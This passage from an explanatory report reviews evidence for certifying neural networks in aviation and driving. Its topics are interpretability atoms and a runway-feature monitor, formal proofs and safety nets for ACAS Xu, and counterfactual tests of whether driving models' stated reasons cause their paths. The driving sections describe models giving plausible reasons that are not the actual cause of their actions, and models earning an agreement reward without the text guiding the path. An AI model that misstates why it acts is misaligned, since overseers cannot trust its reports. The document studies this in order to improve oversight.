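Valentin and colleagues labelled the half of the atoms with the lowest variation contentful and the other half stylistic. This avoids an arbitrary threshold, but it means half the atoms of any network, even a useless one, would count as contentful. The label also depends on the four sources differing in everything except the runway. As the team points out, if all of them show clear skies, an atom for clear sky will be wrongly labelled contentful.

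They checked the labels by eye, using the patches that activated each atom most strongly. Among the atoms shown, the contentful ones respond to threshold markings, the edges of the tarmac and the horizon, and the stylistic ones respond to textures and rendering artefacts. These eight atoms were a "slightly curated" selection, so a certifier would want to see a random sample.

### How much the network relies on the runway

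Valentin and colleagues scored the network's reliance on each atom by multiplying how strongly the final layer weights it by its average strength across all patches. Contentful atoms received 82% of the total score, with a spread of 5 percentage points over five training runs. The team takes this as evidence that the network finds the corners mostly from the runway itself.

The figure is less impressive than it looks because 50% may not be the right baseline. Rarely active atoms tend to have uneven rates and so are classed as stylistic, while often-active atoms tend to score higher. Even a final layer with random weights might therefore give contentful atoms well over half. Running the calculation on such a layer would show whether it does.

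The reliance score can also count atoms that have no effect on the prediction. The final layer compares patches with each other, so an atom that adds the same amount to every patch's score doesn't move the predicted corner, but it would still raise the reliance score.

A second network, which the team trained without using an already trained vision model, gives a further reason for doubt. Its median error was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first network, yet its contentful share was 80%, statistically indistinguishable from the first network's 82%. The share therefore didn't distinguish the better network from the worse one.

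The 2018 sanity checks suggest another control, which is to test the method on a model with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied sparse autoencoders, a different way of splitting embeddings into a few active features, to language models with up to about seven billion weights and to copies with random weights. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained models on the usual measures, including how accurately another model could describe them. But the random models' features were simpler and mostly responded to single words or word fragments.

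That result concerns text and a different algorithm, so it may not carry over to runway images. But the runway study's evidence is partly of the same kind, that the atoms reproduce the embeddings well and that people can recognise what the atoms respond to. Valentin and colleagues did not report the same analysis on a landing network with random weights.

### A monitor for missing runway features

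The most practical part of the study is a monitor that runs during the approach. EASA's guidance already calls for checks on a system's inputs and outputs. Valentin and colleagues link their monitor to the guidance's human-factors objectives on the system's "situation representation", which they interpret as the embeddings. An image may be ordinary and the output may look confident even though the features the network normally uses are absent. They call such an image "out of model scope", and the system should then discard its prediction.

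For each image, the monitor averages the embeddings, giving more weight to patches that counted more towards the corners, and lists which atoms are present. It then calculates the probability that the image is usable:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + β₁a₁ + β₂a₂ + …)).

Here a is 1 if an atom is present and 0 if not. The number b can't be positive, so the probability p is at most 0.5 when the monitor finds no atoms. The weights β can't be negative, so finding an atom never lowers p. If b is −3 and the weights are 2.5 for threshold markings, 1.8 for runway edges and 0.7 for the horizon, p is 0.88 with all three present and 0.09 with only the horizon.

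In the version the team describes in detail, the monitor used only 34 of the 512 atoms, and 78% of these were contentful. The other seven or eight were stylistic, so the monitor's trust assessment depends partly on how the image looks.

The team tested the monitor on normal images and on crops from the same pictures that left out all four corners of the runway. It achieved an AUROC of 0.96, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen normal image higher than a randomly chosen crop 96% of the time. Its error rates also depend on where the developer sets the alarm. If the scores for both groups followed bell curves of equal width, an alarm set to make the two error rates equal would miss about 11% of the crops and reject about 11% of the normal images. For comparison, certification rules for large airliners allow a catastrophic failure condition no more than about once in a billion flight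 hours.

The test also shows only that the monitor can detect whether an image contains a runway. This would be useful if the system that finds the runway cropped the wrong part of the image, but it is much easier than detecting snow on the markings or a taxiway that resembles a runway. If the network chose the left runway instead of the right, all the usual features would be present and the monitor would presumably raise no alarm. The team excluded the patch with the coloured square from its analysis of the atoms, so the study does not show how the network uses the instruction.

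### What a pilot could use

An airliner on final approach at 140 knots covers about 72 metres a second. A heat map that highlighted the runway would reassure the pilot, but it wouldn't reveal a two-pixel error in the predicted runway corners, which would be too small for her to see anyway. Drawing the four predicted corners over the camera picture would be more useful. This wouldn't explain the prediction, but she would notice at once if the corners were on the wrong runway.

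The monitor could give the pilot a simple warning, such as "Runway features missing, position discarded". She could then fly by her other instruments or break off the approach. The names of the missing atoms would mean little to her, though they might help an engineer. If the atoms for threshold markings were repeatedly missing at one airport, for example, the paint there might have worn off.

### What a safety case would need

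The developer who submits heat maps as evidence that a ship detector responds to hulls and not to wakes should first show that the heat-map method passes a randomisation test on that detector. A harder test, following the 2022 study, would be to train a second copy of the detector with a planted false cue, mix its maps with the real detector's, and ask reviewers who don't know about the cue to pick out the defective network. If they can't, their approval of the real detector's maps is weak evidence that it responds to hulls.

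As with Shapley values, a direct test is better evidence. The developer could edit the wakes out of several thousand images and count how many detections disappear. The certifier could limit how many may disappear.

The landing study needs an equivalent intervention. Valentin and colleagues leave this for future work, along with specifying which atoms ought to be contentful and checking whether the same atoms appear after retraining. In the simplest version, an engineer would remove one atom from the embeddings and measure how far the predicted corners move. Removing the atoms for runway edges should move the corners a lot, while removing those for one simulator's grass should barely move them. If the results matched the reliance scores, a certifier would have good evidence that the scores describe the network's computation.

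The developer would need to test the monitor separately on images from real aircraft cameras, including images taken at night, in rain and in snow, with the alarm threshold fixed beforehand. The developer would also have to report how often the monitor misses each kind of dangerous error and how often it rejects a good image late in the approach. The test should also compare the monitor with a plain classifier trained to recognise unusable images. If the classifier catches more of them, a certifier should prefer it for the alarm, even though the atoms provide a better explanation.

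## An aircraft collision-avoidance network checked by proof instead of explanation

Certifiers may not need explanations at all if they should prefer a plain alarm to an explainable one whenever the plain one catches more errors. Researchers have tested this idea most thoroughly on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its experimental neural networks are small enough for a computer to prove statements about their outputs for every input in a region, even though nobody understands how the networks reach their answers.

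### Forty-five small networks

The designers of ACAS Xu calculated the best advice for a huge number of encounters between two aircraft and stored it in a table. Even a heavily thinned version of that table takes up more than 2 GB, which is too much for many certified flight computers, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce it. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied a prototype with 45 networks that together take up less than 3 MB.

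Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. The system chooses one of 45 networks based on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The network scores five options: "clear of conflict", a weak turn left or right (1.5 degrees a second), and a strong turn left or right (3 degrees a second). The system selects the option with the lowest score. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 adjustable parameters.

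Testers had run the collision-avoidance logic through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues consider this insufficient for a network, because it also gives advice in situations between the simulated ones, where a wrong answer could go undetected.

### One property in words and symbols

Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties that the networks ought to have. According to the third, a network must never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. In symbols, for every input with

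1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v(own) ≥ 980 and v(intruder) ≥ 960,

the scores must satisfy

s(clear) > min{s(weak left), s(weak right), s(strong left), s(strong right)}.

Here ρ is the distance in feet, and θ and ψ are the intruder's direction and relative heading in radians. Speeds are in feet per second. A relative heading of 3.10 radians is about 178 degrees, so the aircraft are almost exactly head-on.

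The two aircraft are also less than a second from colliding, since they approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second. In that time, a strong turn would move an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways. Proving this property rules out an absurd answer but doesn't show that the system prevents collisions. To show that, engineers must also model how both aircraft move after each piece of advice, as later researchers did for simplified versions of the system.

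A program called a solver tries to prove the property by searching for a counterexample, an input in the region for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. If the solver proves that none exists, the property holds throughout the region.

The neurons make this search difficult. Each one adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero if it is not. If it were known which neurons were "on" (passing on a positive number), the network would reduce to linear equations, and the standard simplex algorithm could settle the question quickly. But 300 neurons with two states each allow about 10⁹⁰ combinations.

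Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, avoids trying most of these. It starts with trial values that may contradict each other and repairs the contradictions one by one. As it does so, it narrows the range of values each neuron can take, which often shows that a neuron stays on or stays off throughout the region. It considers a neuron's two states separately only after repairing that neuron five times. After it had split about a tenth of the neurons in this way, the narrowed ranges often determined the states of all the others.

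### Two neurons by hand

A toy network shows both possible outcomes. Its only input, x, is the distance to the intruder in thousands of feet, and the region runs from 0 to 2. It has two neurons and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 1)

d = 0.5 + h₁ − 2h₂

The output d is the score for "clear of conflict" minus the score for the best turn. The network chooses the option with the lower score, so it is safe if d is always above zero.

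The solver can first compute ranges. In this region h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, so d can't be lower than 0.5 + 0 − 2 = −1.5. This bound is too loose to prove anything, because it combines h₁ = 0, which occurs only at x = 0, with h₂ = 1, which occurs only at x = 2. But the ranges also show that x is never negative, so h₁ always equals x and the solver only has to consider two cases for h₂.

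| Second neuron | Distances | d | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0 to 1 | 0.5 + x | 0.5, at x = 0 |
| On | 1 to 2 | 2.5 − x | 0.5, at x = 2 |

The output never falls below 0.5, so the property holds for every distance in the region, including those that nobody tested.

If training had produced a weight of −3 instead of −2, d would be 3.5 − 2x with the second neuron on, which is −0.5 at x = 2. The solver would return that distance as a counterexample, and an engineer could confirm it by running the network once. A tester who tried only 0, 500, 1,000 and 1,500 feet would have seen the network pass every time.

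### From days to two minutes

In 2017, Katz and colleagues obtained these results for the ten properties:

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. With a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts |
| 2. In the same encounters, "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples |
| 3 and 4. With an intruder close ahead, the advice is never "clear" | 42 each | All proved |
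| 5, 6, 9 and 10. The network gives the expected advice in a particular region | 1 each | All proved |
| 7. With large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | Timeout |
| 8. With large vertical separation and previous advice of "weak left", the advice is "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample |

The proofs for the first property took about 110 hours in total. The counterexample for the eighth property was a real fault, because the network disagreed with the table on that input, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The second property was itself mistaken, and the developers decided that the networks were behaving acceptably, because they tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away.

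Solvers have improved greatly since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports on an annual competition that this time allowed solvers 116 seconds for each of 186 questions about ACAS Xu. The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, which covered many kinds of network. The largest network had 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The runner-up's makers had built their solver in two months with an AI coding agent.

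The properties checked for large networks are much narrower. For image classifiers, a typical property is that the label stays the same if no pixel's brightness changes by more than 1/255 or 2/255 of the full scale. One classifier in the competition labelled 83.5% of its test images correctly, but a solver could prove that the label would stay the same under such changes for only 66%. Even a proof for every image would not cover fog or a wet lens, unless somebody first described those mathematically.

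The solvers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and an unfinished tool with a late bug did so 955 times. Rounding is another problem, because many solvers reason about exact numbers while the network runs on a computer that rounds. Certifiers would have good reason to insist that solvers produce proofs that a separate program could check, a requirement that Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal.

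Certifiers may also want a failure rate instead of a yes-or-no answer. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) describes a method for calculating upper and lower bounds on the probability that an ACAS Xu network violates a property. These bounds are only as accurate as the assumptions about how often each kind of encounter occurs.

The same approach could work for ships when a network's inputs are a few meaningful numbers. The Osaka model steers by quantities such as distance, bearing and speed, so an engineer could use a solver to check whether it ever turns to port when a vessel is crossing from starboard within three miles. This method can't check whether the ship's camera detects every wooden fishing boat, because nobody can define the set of all images that contain one.

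### Keeping the network's mistakes in a table

Proofs of ten properties still leave most of the network's advice unchecked. A safety net is a design that checks all of it, at least on a grid. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, describes the steps:

1. Train a network to reproduce the original table of advice.
2. Run it on every entry in the table.
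3. Store each entry that it gets wrong in a second, smaller table.
4. In flight, look in the small table first, and use the network only if the situation isn't there.

The combined system then agrees with the original table on every entry, even if the network is poor, though a worse network makes the second table larger. The developers can also train the network on all the data and let it memorise as much as it can, because the grid contains no unseen cases.

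The German team tried this on open-source, simplified versions of the horizontal and vertical collision-avoidance systems. Sizes are in MiB, which are slightly larger than megabytes.

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Grid points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Size of the table of mistakes | 1.5 | 221.4 |

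Both systems would fit in a flight computer with 512 MB of memory, whereas the original table needs at least 4 GiB. The team argues that the complete check satisfies several of EASA's learning-assurance objectives, including the one about how much performance could drop on unseen data.

The guarantee covers only the grid points. In flight, the system rounds each situation to the nearest one. If the 41 directions in the horizontal grid are evenly spaced, they are nine degrees apart, so the system may place an intruder 10,000 feet away nearly 800 feet to one side of its true position. The right advice for the grid point may be wrong for the real encounter. Damour and colleagues avoided this problem in an earlier safety net, published in 2021. They tried to prove that the network agreed with the table throughout each of 304,000 small boxes, and stored the boxes for which the proof failed. But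 their safety net covered only one pair of speeds and a single moment in the vertical approach.

The simplified systems are also much smaller than the real one. The horizontal version assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. A full ACAS Xu grid would have more than a billion points for each network. The German team warns against using the sizes it reports as estimates for a certified product.

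Most importantly, the design needs a complete table of correct answers. ACAS Xu has one because its designers calculated the advice before a network was trained, but a detector that learns from labelled photographs has no comparable table.

### The case for asking for reasons

Some engineers would conclude from this evidence that a certifier needs to know only what a system does. Katz and colleagues automate the checking because they regard large networks as incomprehensible to people. With a safety net, the guarantee doesn't even depend on what is inside the network. Developers can add a monitor for conditions outside the specification, such as the Stanford team's check for missing runway features, and the certifier can judge that monitor, too, by its error rates.

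The weak point in this position is the specification. Luettig and colleagues quote the definitions of the three Overarching Properties that the FAA supports. "Intent" means that the specified behaviour correctly and completely captures what people want. "Correctness" means that the system does what its designers specified. "Innocuity" means that any part the specification doesn't require has no unacceptable effect. A proof is excellent evidence of correctness, but it can't establish that the specification is complete.

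Lee, Zhu and colleagues (*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, 2026) see a similar gap in traditional safety cases, which rely on precise specifications and known hazards. They focus mainly on generative AI, whose developers discover many of its abilities only after training. Their classification of evidence includes formal proofs, test results and findings about a model's internal mechanisms, and they expect a real safety case to combine several kinds.

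Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, show how explanations could enter such a case. A safety-case pattern is a reusable outline of an argument, which a developer fills in for a particular system. Theirs starts with the claim that the system is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context, and divides it into three parts:

- The method produces the type of explanation needed, and the explanation is faithful enough to the system.
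- The explanation reaches the right people at the right time and place.
- Its format suits them.

Ward and Habli apply the pattern to a system that diagnoses eye disease. One network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and a second network uses the map to suggest a diagnosis. Doctors follow the same two steps, so they can judge whether the map is right. Ward and Habli call the map faithful by definition because it is a working part of the system. The second network can't respond to anything in the scan that is missing from the map. Both networks remain opaque, but doctors can check the map between them for errors.

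This is a much stronger kind of explanation than a heat map drawn afterwards. Ward and Habli warn that even accurate after-the-fact explanations can mislead, because they may not reflect causes, several may fit equally well, and small changes in the input may alter them. Their pattern helps a developer argue that a system is interpretable enough, but it doesn't settle whether a certifier should demand interpretability. In separate guidance, Ward describes interpretability as one way of providing assurance.

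In *Explainable AI*, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) propose moving certification from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding" by supplementing performance tests with explanations. Certifiers would compare a model's explanations with known physics, examine how the explanations change under unusual conditions, and treat inconsistent explanations as a sign that the model is uncertain. They hope these checks will catch a model that gives right answers for wrong reasons before it encounters a situation where those reasons fail.

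The aim is sensible, but Vinuesa and colleagues rely on methods such as SHAP and saliency maps, whose results can be no better than a guess or look much the same for a sound and a defective network. They acknowledge that explanations can create a false sense of understanding, and they call for rigorous validation. Their article proposes a certification scheme but reports no trial of it. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) is more cautious, concluding that explanation methods are valuable in a safety case but can't assure safety by themselves.

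### A property nobody wrote down

Suppose one of the ACAS Xu networks has a fault that none of the ten properties covers. When an intruder is 8,000 feet away to the right and flying at 300 to 310 feet per second, the network outputs a strong right turn, towards the intruder.

A solver won't find this fault, because nobody has told it to check for it. Random simulation might, if enough encounters fall within that narrow range of speeds. A safety net will correct the advice at every grid point in the range, since the original table is correct there. If the range lies between two grid points, the system will round the speed to one of them and probably avoid the fault.

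An explanation of an ordinary encounter at another speed would probably look normal. If an engineer happened to examine the faulty encounter, she would notice the wrong turn before she looked at the reason for it. Explanations would help most if the fault were part of a wider pattern. SHAP might attribute much of the network's output to the intruder's speed in encounters where it should hardly matter, and this might make her suspicious. She could then use the solver to check whether a small change in that speed ever reverses the direction of the turn. Her conclusion would rest on the solver's result, so it wouldn't matter much if the explanation was unfaithful.

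She might also have thought of that question without an explanation. Broad properties can catch faults that nobody foresaw. For example, mirroring an encounter should normally mirror the advice. The competition's new specification format allows properties that compare two runs of a network, so engineers can now state such a rule directly.

A requirement missing from the original table is harder to discover. If the designers never considered a second intruder approaching from the left while the first approaches from the right, the network could satisfy all ten properties and the safety net could match the table perfectly while the system turned the aircraft into the second intruder's path. A faithful explanation would be "Strong left: intruder on the right". Somebody who could see both intruders would notice the omission. But a certifier could have found the same gap months earlier just by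 reading the documented list of inputs, which has room for only one intruder.

The Tempe crash also involved a missing requirement, that the software keep an object's history when its label changed. Investigators could trace the fault because the software had recorded its labels and predicted paths, which the system itself used, like the map of the retina. If a single network had turned camera images directly into steering and braking, they would have had only the images and the car's movements.

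For ship A, this suggests using different evidence for different parts. A solver or a safety net could check the planner if the planner receives a short list of vessels with their positions and speeds. The detector needs sea trials and a monitor, because nobody can specify its task completely. The ship should log the list that the detector sends to the planner and show it to the operator. If the ship hits a wooden fishing boat, an investigator can then tell whether the detector missed the boat or the planner ignored it.

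## Driving models that state their reasons in words

In many newer driving systems, a single model turns camera images directly into a planned path, so unlike ship A, they have no list of detected objects to log. Some of these models also produce a sentence, such as "Slow down for the pedestrian entering the crosswalk". If the path depends on that sentence, the sentence serves the same purpose as Ward and Habli's map of the retina; otherwise, it is closer to a heat map drawn afterwards.

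### From camera images to a sentence and a path

Engineers call these systems vision-language-action models, because they take in images and output both text and movement. The British company Wayve built early examples, the LINGO models. LINGO-2 can produce a commentary together with a planned path, as Yu, Feng and Elbaum note in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026). Researchers have since concentrated on Alpamayo, a family of models from the chip company NVIDIA, partly because NVIDIA publishes the weights, so anyone can test them.

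*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on an early version, describes three stages:

1. An encoder turns each camera image into about 160 tokens, lists of numbers that a language model can process in the same way as pieces of words.
2. A language model takes these tokens and the car's recent motion, and generates a reason about 40 tokens long.
3. A smaller network, the action expert, starts from random numbers and refines them in a few steps into accelerations and curvatures for the next 6.4 seconds. A formula converts these into 64 positions, a tenth of a second apart.

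The whole process takes 99 milliseconds, of which the sentence takes 70.

In the third stage, the action expert can use everything the language model has computed about the images, the motion and the sentence, so the sentence can influence the path but doesn't have to. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes models with an even looser connection, which produce text and path side by side from the same visual features, without the path explicitly depending on the text.

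### How NVIDIA teaches a model to give reasons

NVIDIA's Chain of Causation training set contains written reasons for driving decisions and covers 700,000 video segments of recorded driving. For a sudden event, the labelling uses a reference point about half a second before the car changes its behaviour. A human annotator first watches the two seconds before that point and lists what might matter, such as a red light. The annotator then watches the next six seconds, chooses at most one decision about speed and one about steering from fixed lists, and writes a sentence linking the decision to its causes. This order stops annotators from citing something that had not happened yet.

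People label or check roughly a tenth of the data, and AI models such as GPT-5 label the rest. Both can only infer the driver's reasons from the recording. A model that imitates these labels learns to produce the reason an observer would give, which may have little to do with how the model itself chooses a path.

NVIDIA then uses reinforcement learning with separate rewards. Another AI model grades the reason from 0 to 5 against the label. A program checks agreement by translating the planned path into simple movements, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and comparing them with the behaviour described in the sentence. The model gets one point if both speed and steering match, and none otherwise. A third reward covers the quality of the path itself. *Alpamayo-R1* reports the effects on a small version of the model:

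| Training | Grade for reasons | Agreement | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reward for reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Rewards for reasons and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Rewards for reasons, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding a model only for good reasons improved its sentences but made them match the path less often. Rewarding agreement between sentence and path fixed this, but a model can earn that reward without using its sentence to choose the path, because it can derive each separately from the same images.

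### The versions of 2026 and their use on roads

NVIDIA (2026) launched Alpamayo 1 in January. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, the first models had 10 billion parameters, and Alpamayo 2 Super, whose weights were released on 4 August, has 34 billion. In November, NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) covered models small and fast enough to run on a car's own computer. Leiphone's *英伟达博客发声* calls the new version Alpamayo 2 Edge and reports a 48.9% improvement in performance in closed-loop driving, where the car's actions change what it encounters next.

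NVIDIA has used Alpamayo R1 to drive a test vehicle through city traffic without human intervention. Its launch announcement names JLR, Lucid and Uber, which suggests commercial interest but doesn't show that their cars use the model on public roads. *NVIDIA unveils Alpamayo family to advance safe, reasoning-based autonomous driving* describes the models as teachers that developers use to train smaller models for the car. The smaller model may drive better because its teacher learned from written reasons, but its own explanations may be less faithful, or it may not produce any.

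### A true sentence about the wrong cause

The sentence a driving model gives to explain its planned path can be plausible and match that path without being a cause of it.

A car is travelling at 8 metres a second, with a crosswalk 25 metres ahead. Over the last two seconds it has slowed from 11 metres a second for a bus that has since turned off. A pedestrian steps onto the crosswalk. The model outputs "Slow down for the pedestrian entering the crosswalk" and a path that stops the car after 21 metres. The pedestrian is real, and the car does slow down. An engineer then reruns the scene, changing one thing at a time.

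| Change | Sentence | Planned path |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Slow down for the pedestrian entering the crosswalk" | Stops after 21 m |
| The engineer replaces the sentence | "The crosswalk is clear, keep current speed" | Stops after 21 m |
| The engineer erases the pedestrian from the images | "Keep lane, the road ahead is clear" | Stops after 21 m |
| The engineer changes the recent motion to a steady 8 m/s | "Slow down for the pedestrian entering the crosswalk" | Reaches the crosswalk in 3 seconds without slowing |

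The model was only continuing its earlier braking, so its sentence described the scene correctly but misstated why the model braked. If there is no bus ahead of the car the next day, the model will produce the same reassuring sentence and drive at the pedestrian.

Driving models take shortcuts. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports that they plan largely from text inputs such as the vehicle's state. When the researchers falsified that text, GPT-4o still described the scene correctly but planned a path based on the false data. Driving researchers call a model's tendency to repeat its recent motion the copycat problem. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) lists it as one of two key challenges in training driving models.

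### Whether the words fit the scene and the path

Yu and colleagues collected 150 sentences giving reasons, along with the paths, from the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 in simulations built from real drives. Human annotators judged each sentence without seeing the path. They called it reliable if everything it cited was visible, the proposed manoeuvre was safe and the reason made sense. Fifty sentences failed, 43 at least partly because they cited something the images did not support, such as a vehicle "directly ahead" that was in the next lane. The annotators judged 61 of 75 reasons for keeping to the lane reliable, but only 16 of 42 reasons for changing lanes. The team chose scenes for variety, so these rates do not apply to ordinary driving.

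The annotators then compared the 100 reliable sentences with the paths and found 26 cases where the path did not match the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning of an unsafe path, even if nobody knows whether the sentence influenced the path.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, report much worse agreement for Alpamayo 1.5. In scenes where the model's sentence announced a move to the left or right, they checked whether the path ended on that side. It did in 71 of 155 scenes, about as often as expected by chance. For another model, AutoVLA, it did in 187 of 202 scenes from a different collection.

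The figure for Alpamayo probably understates how often its words and path agree. Many of its sentences describe a "nudge", which NVIDIA's labelling guide defines as a temporary shift, so the car may have returned to the middle of its lane by the end of the path. And if the road bends right, a car that nudges left can still end up to the right of where it was first pointing. Yu and colleagues found that automatic checks became more accurate when they measured the path relative to the lane, which accounts for such bends.

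### Changing the words and watching the path

To test whether a sentence causes the path, researchers keep the images and recent motion fixed, change or delete the sentence, and run the model again. Manalu and colleagues did this with four models. They deleted the sentence, replaced it with meaningless dots, swapped in the decision from another scene, or changed the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". They also reworded each sentence without changing its meaning, because a model may react to any new wording.

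The table shows how many metres the path moved on average, after subtracting the effect of the rewording. The last column shows the movement when the researchers blanked the cameras.

| Model | Deleted | Dots | Other scene's decision | Decision rewritten | Decision negated from a template | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |
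| Alpamayo R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |

The first three models drove through 349 real traffic events, and ORION drove through 799 scenes from another dataset. AutoVLA and ORION reacted mostly to whether normal text was present, and much less to its meaning. Instructing ORION to do the opposite had no more effect than rewording the text.

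Changing the meaning of Alpamayo 1.5's sentence did change the path, but deleting the sentence had no more effect than rewording it without changing its meaning. This is probably because the action expert can plan nearly the same path from the images alone, and the sentence matters mainly when it contradicts them.

Manalu and colleagues call the connection between Alpamayo 1.5's stated reasons and its driving weak, since even rewriting the model's decision moved its path only 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. That comparison is harsh, because a car without cameras has almost no information to drive by. Rewriting the decision moved the end of the path by an average of 2.1 metres, more than half the width of a typical lane.

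*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about the same model. The team, at Uber, inserted sentences while the models drove in a simulator. On an empty road, a sentence about a car ahead made Alpamayo 1.5 brake, and after 5.9 seconds it had travelled 20 metres less than with its own sentences. As a control, the team removed the model's own sentence and put it back unchanged, and the planned path stayed exactly the same.

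Inserting a sentence that ORION had produced while braking into other situations shortened its planned path by an average of 0.44 metres. The same words in random order shortened the path by 0.43 metres, and the single word "depicts", repeated over and over, shortened it by 0.85 metres, so the effect seems not to have depended on the sentence's meaning. Yet ORION's sentences matched its driving better than Alpamayo 1.5's did. Alpamayo's text and driving often disagreed because, when it approached a stopped car, the model kept generating instructions to slow down after it had already slowed to a crawl. A certifier who checked only for agreement would have preferred ORION, even though its words had a less meaningful effect on its driving.

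The two studies are compatible if the sentence matters most when the images don't determine what the car should do. An empty road gives the car no reason to brake, so a sentence about an obstacle can change the path a lot. In real traffic, the images usually determine the decision. The simulator's artificial images may also have weakened Alpamayo's vision, because its developers trained it on real ones. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat their effect sizes as upper bounds.

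In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found no effect from giving Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory reasons in the one scene they tried. In a larger test, they asked 13 models about causes in traffic, such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, below the 45.8% expected from guessing. Answers in an unreadable format counted as wrong, so the score may understate the model's understanding. Across the 13 models, answer accuracy did not correlate with path accuracy.

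Training for agreement between a model's stated reasons and its driving may have strengthened the causal link between them. Negating the stated decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's path six times as far as that of Alpamayo R1, whose released version had no reinforcement learning. Nguyen and colleagues also found effects three to five times weaker in R1 and attribute the difference to 1.5's extra training. But they note that 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward.

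### Changing the scene instead

Manalu and colleagues also erased the object that a sentence named, along with its shadow and reflections, and reran the model. In 157 such cases from Alpamayo 1.5, the new sentence no longer cited the missing object. But the path did not always follow the new sentence. In one scene, the original sentence gave a stopped truck as the reason for nudging right. With the truck erased, the new sentence gave another vehicle as the reason for nudging left, but the path stayed roughly the same.

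*Lost in Fog* (2026) disturbed Alpamayo R1's camera images. The planned path shifted by an average of 21.8 metres when the stated reason also changed, compared with 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. The study proposes using a change of reason as an alarm. This could work even if the stated reason has no influence on the path, because a bad image can spoil both. But the study compared each disturbed image with a clean one, which a car in real fog doesn't have.

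Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, explain why agreement between a sentence and a path can't prove that the sentence caused the path. They define a strictly faithful model as one in which the images affect the path only through the written reasoning. In such a model, every step of the reasoning must agree with the next. But consistency doesn't prove that a model is strictly faithful, because a model can produce perfectly consistent text and still calculate its path in some other way.

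That standard may be too strict for driving. "Slow down for the pedestrian" doesn't include the distance to the crosswalk, so the action expert needs the images to decide how hard to brake. A more reasonable standard would require the decision to slow down to depend on the sentence, while the images supply the distances.

### What developers gain

NVIDIA argues for written reasons mainly because they could help in rare situations, which are hard to anticipate and train for. There is some evidence that they do. A small Alpamayo model trained with reasons had a 12% lower path error in difficult scenes than one trained on paths alone. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, the car left the road in 17% without reasons and 11% with them. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, a difference well within the margin of error.

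Reasons can improve driving without being faithful. For 200 scenes, Foutter and colleagues had an annotator compare sentences from two Alpamayo models, one of which had additional reinforcement learning. The extra training often improved the path even where the sentence stayed the same or got worse. Good driving also doesn't require a large language model. KE:SAI trained a camera-only model with 68 million parameters in under a day, and it scored higher than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in NVIDIA's own simulator.

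The case for debugging is stronger, because an engineer can test what a sentence suggests. If the text keeps mentioning speed bumps on a flat road, she can look for what triggers it in the images. NVIDIA points out that developers can compare the outputs of a single model more easily than those of several. An engineer could search a million recorded drives for moments when the text mentions a pedestrian but the path has the car speeding up, and examine those moments first.

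### What the text offers other readers

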